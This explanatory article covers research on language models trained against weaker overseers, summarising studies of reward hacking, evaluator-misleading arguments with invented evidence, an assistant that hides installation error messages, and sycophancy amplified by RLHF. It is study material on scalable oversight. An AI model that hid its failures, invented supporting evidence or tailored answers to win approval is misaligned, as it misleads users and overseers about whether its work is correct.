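# How strong models win approval for wrong answers from overseers who know less

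## What does it mean to win approval for a wrong answer?

Developers train language models partly on approval. An overseer, which can be a person or a second model, judges answers, and training makes answers like the approved ones more frequent. The model being trained is the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning. Training on approval works well enough while the overseer can tell right answers from wrong ones. When the overseer can't, a wrong answer that looks right gets the same approval as a right one, and training may produce more wrong answers like it.

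*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a training run in which a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) was rewarded only by the verdict of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. At step 57, the smaller model answered a problem asking how many pictures Randy, Peter and Quincy drew altogether, given that Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. It correctly worked out that Peter drew 5 + 3 = 8 and Quincy drew 8 + 20 = 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge that finds every line of the working sensible and doesn't redo the last addition will approve this answer. The larger model gave it 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

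### How approval becomes a training signal

The best-known way of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers have used on ChatGPT, Claude, Llama 2 and many other models. People first rate some of the policy's answers, often by picking the better of two answers to the same question. Paying people to rate every answer in a long training run would cost far too much, so developers train a separate model, the reward model, to imitate the ratings. The policy then answers many more questions, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

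The imitation usually rests on a simple statistical picture of the rater. If G(A) is the value of answer A, the probability that the rater picks A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and β, a positive number, sets how reliably the rater follows the difference. Two equally good answers split the vote, and a large difference makes the choice nearly certain. With enough comparisons one can work back to G, up to a constant that makes no difference to training. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that this holds only if the rater sees everything that bears on the answer. A rater who sees part of it picks by what the answer appears to be worth, and the same calculation then recovers the apparent value.

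In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators on answers from before and after RLHF. They distinguish three quantities. The first is whether the answer is correct, as careful experts without a time limit would establish. The second is the verdict of a person who has only a few minutes to judge it. The third is the score that a reward model gives in place of that verdict during training. The policy is trained only on this score. A wrong answer that scores highly will mislead people only if they share the reward model's weaknesses, which is likely because the reward model learned from people's ratings.

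When an AI judge gives the reward, training can skip human ratings and a separate reward model, and the policy trains directly against the overseer. Wang's judge reads a problem, a proposed solution and a question asking whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends on how much more probable "Yes" is than "No" as the judge's next word. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF stands for "reinforcement learning from AI feedback"), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead sample eight verdicts on each solution and average them, so six favourable verdicts give a reward of 0.75. Researchers call both judges reference-free because neither has the correct answer to compare with. Both are also frozen, which means they do not change while the policy trains. Over 150 steps of one of Wang's runs, at 64 answers per step, the same unchanged judge scored 9,600 answers.

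Researchers commonly say that the policy "exploits" its overseer, a word that describes what training selects for and implies no intention. In Wang's runs, the policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and the algorithm made the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. If a wrong total scores well because the judge did not redo the addition, answers of that sort become more frequent, whether or not anything in the policy represents the total as wrong. Most of the accepted errors that Wang examined were ordinary wrong solutions, with a bad plan or a slip in the arithmetic. Wen and colleagues call the misleading of evaluators by ordinary RLHF "U-Sophistry", where the U means "unintended" by the developers. Lang and colleagues mention, but set aside, a separate line of research that includes intention in the definition of deception.

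Winning approval for a wrong answer is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. In an old example, a boat in a video game collected points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. Anyone who watched the boat could see that something had gone wrong. A convincing wrong answer is harder to deal with, because a developer would have to notice the fault using the same judgement that has already missed it.

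### Approval, accuracy and false positives

The approval rate is the share of all answers that the overseer accepts as correct. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct according to a check the overseer does not control. The false positive rate is the share of only the wrong answers that the overseer accepts. The following invented figures are for 100 answers to the same questions before and after training.

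| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 40 |
| Correct answers accepted | 36 | 36 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 | 48 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 80% |

Approval rose by 24 points only because the overseer now approves 24 wrong answers that it used to reject. The model did not improve, but a developer who looks only at approval will conclude that it improved by 24 points.

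Wang measured a milder form of the same pattern with the pupil and marker of the picture sum. Over 150 training steps, the share of test answers that the marker accepted rose from 66% to 78%, but accuracy was 61% at both the start and the end. The marker's reward, rather than a limit on what the small model could learn in so short a run, seems to be why accuracy didn't improve. When Wang repeated the recipe with the correct answers as the reward, accuracy rose by about 5 points.

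The questions a model gets wrong after training may differ from those it got wrong before, and may be harder to mark. Wen and colleagues therefore compare false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both times.

### Why an overseer misses an error

Sometimes an overseer approves a wrong answer because it hasn't seen all the relevant information. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that tries to install software on a user's computer and fails. The assistant can leave the error message in the log or send it where the user will not see it. A user who compares the two resulting logs and mistakes the clean one for a success will prefer it, and training on that preference teaches the assistant to hide error messages. This special case of missing knowledge is an information gap, meaning that the overseer could have judged correctly if it had seen the missing information.

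An overseer can also see the whole question and still lack the knowledge to judge an answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Four of the five participants averaged 57% without help. They could see the full questions but had not studied the subjects.

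With mathematics, the difficulty is more often the reasoning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues showed their judge each competition-style problem and the whole visible solution, but the judge solved only about 66% of the problems when it tried them itself. For the remaining third, it had no reliable answer of its own to compare with the one it was shown.

Sometimes the overseer does not do the work needed to check an answer. Bowman and colleagues gave other participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model mark answers to school mathematics problems, 93% of which it could solve by itself. When asked only to score the answer in front of it, the model accepted 65% of the wrong ones, even before any training against its verdicts. The picture sum is probably another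 example. Wang did not record how often the marker solves such problems, but it can almost certainly add 5, 8 and 28.

These causes call for different remedies. More time helps a marker who is rushed, but not one who is missing a page. Yet experiments often mix the causes. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too little time to read most of it, so the time limit also restricted their access to information. Their programmers had ten minutes per program, which limited both time and reasoning. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) assumes a user who lacks the attention or the expertise to check the result, without separating the two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) deliberately combines several sources of asymmetry, on the grounds that each has its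 own limitations.

There is some evidence that the difference matters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who heard two models argue against each other with judges who answered alone. Hearing the argument helped when the judge had not seen the source text, but the results were mixed on tasks where nothing was withheld.

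### Putting a number on the gap

The knowledge gap is the information relevant to the answer that the policy knows or can work out but the overseer does not know and cannot work out. Researchers measure this gap only indirectly, using proxies that sometimes give conflicting results.

The easiest way to measure the gap between overseer and policy is by parameter count. The model that graded the picture sum had 4.9 times as many parameters as the pupil, but still marked the sum correct. Task accuracy is closer to what matters because it compares how well the overseer and policy solve the same problems. It can also change during training. In the mathematics runs of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the policy began slightly below its judge and soon overtook it, so the gap they wanted to study appeared only after training began. One of Wang's judges had 0.39 times the parameters of the policy it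 marked but solved 58.5% of the test problems against the policy's 61%, so the gap was large by parameter count but small by accuracy.

An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, expresses strength through wins and losses. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set an overseer with rating E_G against an opponent with rating E_H and use the standard formula for the overseer's chance of winning:

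p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues fit a separate rating for skill at each oversight task and relate these to a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. They admit that the general rating is an imperfect proxy and may partly reflect what people like. This is awkward for a study of overseers, because a rating built from users' votes is itself a record of approval.

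Judge AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one; 0.5 is chance. The marker of the picture sum had an AUC of 0.873 on the pupil's answers before training. On the answers of a still smaller policy, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families had AUCs of 0.885, 0.842 and 0.829, so size does not settle it. AUC describes the overseer alone, and Wang turns it into a gap by subtracting the policy's accuracy after putting both on the same scale:

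gap = logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

For the picture sum this gives 1.49, with the judge ahead.

Withheld text is unlike the other sources of a knowledge gap because the experimenter creates the gap by hiding a passage from the overseer and showing it to the model. The experimenter then knows exactly what the overseer is missing, but this is a rather special kind of ignorance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the objection that hidden passages and verified quotations limit how fully such experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

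### Why the answers have to be known

All of this research studies overseers who do not know the answer, on tasks where someone else does. Researchers need that independent answer because without it they could not tell whether a rise in approval came from improvement or reward hacking.

The standard design is sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is more capable than the overseers but less capable than experts. The overseers work with the model and may not consult the experts, who judge the result only at the end. A cheaper version, which Bowman and colleagues used, replaces the experts with an existing answer key. The overseers must really lack the relevant knowledge, which is hard to arrange. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two groups of five, one participant did so well without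 help (84% against 57% for the others on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories) that the researchers left that person out of the results.

In training experiments, the answer key must also stay out of the reward. Zhou never puts the key in a prompt or trains on it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues likewise use it only for measurement, except in a comparison run that shows what training on correct answers would achieve. They reason that anyone who had such a key in practice would train on it and not need a judge.

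Automatic checks can mark correct answers wrong, even on school sums. Wang and an AI agent read 300 accepted answers that the automatic check had counted as wrong and found that 17 were correct; the program had picked up the wrong number from the text. Twelve of the 17 were among the 50 answers read for the pupil and marker of the picture sum, so that marker was fooled somewhat less often than the raw count suggests. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues most want overseers for work that has no answer key, such as summaries of very long documents and open-ended research. Applying results from sums to that work requires an extra assumption that the experiments cannot test.

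## Why would rewarding approval produce convincing errors?

An overseer's approvals are of two sorts, correct answers accepted and wrong answers accepted, and training can raise the approval rate by adding to either. Write a for accuracy, F for the false positive rate and T for the true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts. Then a × T of all answers are correct and accepted, (1 − a) × F are wrong and accepted, and

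approval = a × T + (1 − a) × F

Zhou builds an account of reward hacking on this identity. Take an invented policy that is right 20% of the time, and an overseer who accepts 95% of its correct answers. Training leaves both figures alone but raises the false positive rate from 65% to 90%:

before: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.19 + 0.52 = 0.71

after: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.19 + 0.72 = 0.91

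In this invented example, approval has risen from 71% to 91%, but the number of correct answers has not increased. The figures are close to those in Zhou's main experiment, where approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the amount by which approval flatters the policy:

approval − accuracy = (1 − a) × F − a × (1 − T)

F cannot be more than 1, and the share of correct answers that the overseer rejects cannot be less than 0. Approval can therefore exceed accuracy by at most 1 − a. In the example, this maximum is 80 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy grows from 51 points to 71.

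A policy can gain undeserved approval only when it makes errors and its overseer accepts them. If it is right 95% of the time, it can gain at most 5 percentage points this way, even if the overseer accepts every answer. It gains nothing from an overseer who rejects every wrong answer, even if it is wrong 80% of the time. Approval can also fall below accuracy, because overseers sometimes reject correct answers. Zhou found approval 4 points below accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the policy was already right 89% of the time.

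Zhou calls the ceiling falsifiable, which is only partly right. If one measures accuracy and approval at the same time, the ceiling is arithmetic and no experiment could break it. It could fail if one uses accuracy before training to limit the gap after training. For example, if training lowered accuracy from 20% to 10%, the ceiling would rise from 80 points to 90, so the gap could exceed the original limit. An experiment can test whether accuracy holds steady and how close the policy gets to the ceiling.

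### Becoming correct or becoming convincing

The identity also gives the amount of approval the policy gains from each kind of improvement. Turning one answer in a hundred from wrong to correct adds T − F points of approval, since the overseer would have accepted some of those wrong answers anyway. Raising the false positive rate by one point adds 1 − a points. At the start of the invented example, a one-point rise in accuracy adds 0.30 points of approval, and a one-point rise in the false positive rate adds 0.80. Accuracy adds less approval as the errors become more convincing, and once the false positive rate has reached 90%, a one-point rise in accuracy adds only 0.05 points.

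The balance is different for a stronger policy with a sharper overseer. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time and the overseer accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Raising the policy's accuracy by one percentage point then raises the approval rate by 0.65 points, while raising the overseer's false positive rate by one point raises it by 0.10.

How much approval a policy gains by being more correct or more convincing is separate from how hard each is to improve. Correctness is easy to improve when the policy already knows the method and merely slips. Some of its attempts at a problem will then be right, an overseer with any discernment will score those higher on average, and training will make them more frequent. But if a correct answer would take knowledge or a long calculation that the policy can't manage, and the overseer will accept a plausible number in a tidy solution,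 the policy can easily learn to be more convincing.

A control run of Zhou's gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to raise accuracy than approval. With the overseer's verdict as the reward, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. With the correct answers as the reward, and the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by 3 points and approval hardly moved. But Zhou had switched off the policy's step-by-step thinking, and this made correct answers unusually hard to reach. A strict overseer makes convincing errors harder to produce. When Zhou used a Llama model that at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, against 65% for the Qwen model in the main experiment, approval and accuracy diverged less.

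The policy may not be able to answer the question either. When all its attempts are wrong, their rewards differ only by how convincing the overseer finds them, so training can only teach the policy which errors the overseer accepts. Zhou's policy wrote four answers to each training question, and training favoured accepted answers over rejected ones. If one attempt in five is correct, all four are wrong on at least 41% of questions (0.8⁴), and on more if the correct attempts cluster on easy questions.

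So a policy can exploit an overseer on a question it knows no more about than the overseer does. In Zhou's main experiment, the policy and the overseer started as the same model. An overseer who knows the answer is protected, because it rejects all four attempts and the policy then has no difference in reward to learn from. Zhou derives a separate ceiling for overseers who commit to their own answer before they use the policy's.

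### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The identity takes the false positive rate as given, whereas Lang and colleagues derive the overseer's mistakes from what the overseer could see. Let G be the true value of what a policy did. The apparent value, G_obs, is the average of G over everything the overseer thinks may have happened, weighted by the probability the overseer assigns to each possibility. Averaging G and G_obs over everything a policy does gives its true performance, J, and its apparent performance, J_obs. If comparisons are unlimited and the same events always leave the same visible trace, ordinary RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs.

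The rater overestimates some outcomes and underestimates others. Write E⁺ for the average overestimate, counting zero wherever the rater does not overestimate, and E⁻ for the average underestimate, counted in the same way. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If every answer is worth 1 or 0 and the rater gives a firm verdict on each, J_obs is approval, J is accuracy, and this equation matches the earlier one for the gap between them.

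Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The policy looks better, and the rater overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower and J is lower. The rater underestimates the policy less, but the policy really performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done and leaves no time to discuss the next steps.

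Their main theorem is that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that looks worse. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

Lang and colleagues' simplest example is the assistant that hides its error messages. It must install graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running general computations on Nvidia's graphics cards. The user reads only the log. If the CUDA installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers, and a user who sees that log gives each explanation a 50% chance. Using values from one of Lang and colleagues' simulations,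 the four possible outcomes compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| fails and shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| fails and hides the error | −5 | −2 |

Suppose that the CUDA installation works half the time. Trying it with errors visible is worth 3.5 on average, and the overseer sees it as worth 3.5. Trying it with errors hidden is worth 3 on average but appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The overseer's average overestimate, E⁺, rises from 0 to 1.5, which makes this deceptive inflation.

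The user can see that the log doesn't mention CUDA, and they think concealment is as likely as not. Hiding the error still earns more approval, because a log that may mean a harmless stop looks better than a certain failure. If r is the extra penalty that the user attaches to a hidden error (1 in the table), hiding earns more approval whenever the suspicion of concealment is below 5/(5 + r). This threshold is 83% with r = 1, but only 20% for a user who minds concealment much more, with r = 20. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of a simulated user and found that the best policy switched from hiding to open installation where the formula predicts.

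More suspicion does not always help, however. If the installation works only one time in ten and the user's suspicion is 90%, the best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But the log from stopping makes that choice appear to be worth −4.4, while an open attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5 and appears so to the user. In what is called overjustification, RLHF selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because its log gives the user nothing to suspect.

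Giving the learning algorithm an accurate model of what the rater saw and believed recovered the best policy in three of four simulated settings, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It did not help in the setting shown in the table. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the command would have hidden an error, so the user's choices determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A learned reward that wildly overvalues success with the error-hiding command fits those choices perfectly, and more feedback from the same logs would not correct it.

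This theory does not cover a rater who sees a whole proof but cannot follow it, though one could perhaps model that rater as seeing only the steps they understand.

### When training makes an error more common

Lang and colleagues compare policies that are already optimal, whereas Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which way training moves a policy from where it starts. They define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. They assume an idealised form of RLHF that raises reward while penalising distance from the original policy. Such training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(kr), where r is the response's reward and k is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

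Let s be the share of responses that agree with the false belief before training. Let M₁ be the average of e^(kr) over the agreeing responses and M₀ its average over the responses that correct the user. After training the agreeing share is

s × M₁ / (s × M₁ + (1 − s) × M₀)

which is larger than s exactly when M₁ > M₀. That is the condition for amplification. Under weak optimisation it reduces to a comparison of means: sycophancy grows if agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

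Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring responses dominate. In an invented example, half the responses agree with a mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing responses score 0, and one in ten is charming enough to score 5. Corrections therefore score higher on average, 1 against 0.5. Weak optimisation (k = 0.1) lowers the agreeing share slightly, from 50% to 49%, but strong optimisation (k = 1) raises it to 85%, when a developer who checked only average rewards would have expected it to fall.

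Shapira and colleagues add that the effect nearly disappears when the original policy is confident regardless of what the user believes, because s is then close to 0 or 1. This holds only for moderate optimisation. If 1% of the responses agree at the start, the same rewards raise that share to about 6% with k = 1 but to 99% with k = 3.

The bias in the reward comes from the raters. If their choices follow the usual statistical model, agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of a rater choosing agreement, taken over all pairs that offer both, are positive. Corrections can therefore earn more even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is negative. Raters may lean towards agreement because it feels supportive, or because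 they share the user's misconception. Only the second reason is a failure of knowledge, so sycophancy only partly overlaps with the exploitation of ignorant overseers.

The condition applies to any property that a response either has or lacks, not only to sycophancy. One such property is being wrong but accepted. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, every answer with this property earns the full reward. Such answers therefore become more common whenever the overseer rejects anything, even if they score no higher than correct answers. If the starting figures in the invented 20% example describe a hundred answers to a single question, the overseer accepts 19 correct answers and 52 wrong ones. Very strong optimisation removes the 29 rejected answers and keeps the proportions among the rest. Approval reaches 100%, and 73% of the answers are wrong.

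In this ideal case, accuracy rises from 20% to 27% because the overseer is better than chance. It did not rise in Zhou's main experiment, possibly because real training adjusts a network's general way of answering instead of reweighting the answers to one question at a time.

### An incentive and a ceiling, but no rate

None of these formulas includes the number of training steps or the size of the knowledge gap. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that training has already made optimal. In Shapira and colleagues' model, k measures how far training pushes the policy, but the model provides no way to convert k into days or answers. The knowledge gap can matter only through quantities that are in the formulas, such as the false positive rate or the rater's beliefs, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly it affects them.

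Whether the reward favours agreement or correction also varies by question. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Correction had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The theory correctly predicted the direction of these changes, but not how common the prompts that favoured agreement would be.

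The outcome can depend on chance even when the question set, the starting model and the overseer are fixed. Zhou ran the same training five times with a Gemma model that judged its own answers, changing only the random seed. In three runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, approval did not rise. Accuracy before training was 24% in every run, so all five had the same ceiling of 76 points.

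## Did training on human ratings teach models to mislead evaluators?

Researchers often cite Wen and colleagues for the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models better at fooling people. Wen and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters on two tasks, reading and programming. Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after the training, although hardly any more were correct. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reports that the code for the reading task hid most of the text from the model and all of it from the overseer. The human results are still useful, but mainly as evidence about overseers who lack almost all the information they need.

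### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of long passages with multiple-choice questions. Three to five people per question, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to pick an option and argue for it. Wen and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B and first trained it to imitate 531 example answers with arguments.

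The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The starting model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which was first trained to imitate 2,148 reference solutions.

Reinforcement learning then used one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their arguments. The verdicts came from an earlier study of debate between models, by Khan and colleagues, who set their judges no time limit.
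- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 user votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, no large enough set of human verdicts existed, so Wen's team wrote an automatic substitute. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the tests that the starting model's programs passed most often.

The programming reward is a fair imitation of how people check code in ten minutes. In a pilot study, evaluators checked programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward correlated with their verdicts at r = 0.59, almost as well as their verdicts correlated with each other (r = 0.63) and better than full correctness did (r = 0.49). But the policy therefore practised on the kind of test that people would later use to judge it, so one would expect it to pass more of their tests whether or not its programs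 improved.

### How people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues recruited 35 reading evaluators through the freelance site Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The team had first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round of ten items, including readers who agreed with the model blindly and programmers who seemed to submit ChatGPT's verdicts as their own. If anything, this screening should have left evaluators who were harder to fool.

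For the reading task, evaluators had three minutes and could see the question, both options, the whole passage and the model's argument. For the programming task, they had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and no one judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts, with $3 rather than $1.50 for reading and up to $9 for programming.

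Each task had 250 questions. On 200, the two versions of the model were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, and on the other 50 only one version was right. The team then reweighted the verdicts to estimate the results on an ordinary mix of questions.

### More approval, worse judgement

| Reward in training | Approval rate | Evaluation error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
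| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluation error is the share of all answers that the evaluators misjudged, either by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. On the reading task, the error was already above 40% before reinforcement learning, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the error rose above 50%.

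The approval and error figures together show where the extra approval came from. Accepting one more wrong answer raises both approval and error, whereas accepting one more correct answer raises approval and lowers error. If accuracy stayed the same, then

rise in wrong answers accepted = (rise in approval + rise in error) / 2

For programming, this gives 14.35 points, the entire rise in approval. For reading with the general reward, it gives 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, it gives 10.8 points, which is more than the rise in approval, so evaluators must also have accepted about 5 fewer correct answers in every hundred. Accuracy changed slightly, but each point of change alters these figures by only half a point.

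The false positive rates for reading cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had only one wrong option, so both versions of the model defended the same answer, and the rise of about 24 points must come from their arguments. After training, the model cited invented or selected evidence more convincingly. Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes, more often giving wrong answers 100% confidence on reading and 75% on programming.

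### Could something other than the reward explain it?

The effect was widespread, so a few gullible people don't explain the averages. Error rose for 71% of the evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last, for programming, is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05 and comes from only ten people.

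The evaluators tried at least as hard on the later versions. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and had people repeat the evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as withholding approval. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. These results make it hard to attribute the problem to reinforcement learning itself. Something in the imperfect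 rewards made the errors more convincing, though this control doesn't show what.

The team then tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The same method had scored 99.3% on that model, by the same measure as judge AUC, but it did little better than chance on Wen's models. Wen and colleagues conclude that detectors tested on deliberately built deception may fail on the unintended kind. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were guessing and did not represent their wrong answers as wrong, which would leave the probe no signal to find.

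### What the model and its overseer had been shown

Chandna's team wanted to repeat the study with feedback from AI systems, not to check it. They began by running the published code on the reading task with the general reward. At first the results matched those reported, as reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each of their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen's team had not known that the starting model they published already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

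The cause seemed to be that the code cut every passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a larger language model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. For about 86 to 88% of the questions, GPT-4o answered no. Its judgment was reasonably credible, since it answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the full text. However, the test was strict because the shortened text had to settle the answer "unambiguously", and the opening of a story can make one option likelier without doing so. Such partial evidence may explain how accuracy could rise in Wen's control run, if that run used the same shortened passages.

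The reward model had even less to go on. It received the question, the two options and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the passage. This was true of both reading rewards. Four parties had a part in the reading experiment, and they had very different access to the text:

| | Text of the passage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People who settled the correct answers | all | unlimited |
| Policy during training | first 482 tokens | not applicable |
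| Reward model during training | none | not applicable |
| Human evaluators afterwards | all | three minutes |

The last two rows are distinct because the overseer that shaped the arguments could not see the passage, whereas the people who judged the finished arguments could look up a quotation in it if they found it quickly enough. Their false positive rates measure how well arguments developed for an overseer with no knowledge of the text persuade people who are only short of time.

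When the overseer cannot see the passage, the policy also has little incentive to answer correctly. The reward model can seldom distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so it rewards arguments that sound right. A policy that always answers B and invents supporting evidence therefore loses almost no reward.

Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these features of the set-up. This is slightly overstated for the reward model, because an appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, with no passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the code gave the policy a shortened version. A reader would probably assume the passage was omitted for brevity, and the table doesn't show that the policy's passage was shortened.

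### What happened when the text was restored

In their corrected experiment, Chandna and colleagues gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. Many passages exceed Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, so the team switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in about 128,000. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy passed 70%. Wen's policy had ended at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

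The size of the improvement is less clear, because the post gives two starting points. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% according to a note, but from 36% to 70% according to the appendix. The appendix also says that many responses early in training hit the length limit before reaching an answer, which may explain why 36% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If so, some of the gain came from learning to finish in time, but the final accuracy is still far above guessing.

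The team had changed the text, the model and the prompts all at once, so they ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes one change and keeps the rest. They kept the new model and prompts, but took the passage away from the reward model again and shortened the policy's copy. Accuracy fell back to little better than chance, so access to the text clearly mattered for getting answers right, but the reward hacking did not return.

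This second result shows that accuracy no longer fell in the ablation, but it can't show whether the arguments had become better at fooling people, because nobody asked people to judge them. For the ablation, Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes cases where reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, even though Wen's team reported something similar, in that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

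The ablation also conflicts with the claim in the post's summary that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text. In the ablation the text was missing again, yet there was no hacking by the team's definition. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have contributed to the different result, but the team did not test them separately. They argue that the original finding is fragile either way, since it disappears with a different model or with modest changes to the instructions. This seems right, but it is a weaker conclusion than the one in the summary.

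The post may understate the importance of one of the new prompts. The prompt describes an automatic check that searches the passage for each quotation and marks it as genuine or not, and tells the policy that unverified quotations will count against it. A reward model that cannot see the passage could still use these marks to recognise invented quotations. If the ablation kept the check, its overseer had more information than Wen's did, and the policy had less to gain from inventing quotations.

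### What nobody reran

Chandna and colleagues call their experimental evidence "only partial", though they think the faults in the code are enough by themselves to cast doubt on the original conclusions. Each run with full passages needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and the team could run only one at a time.

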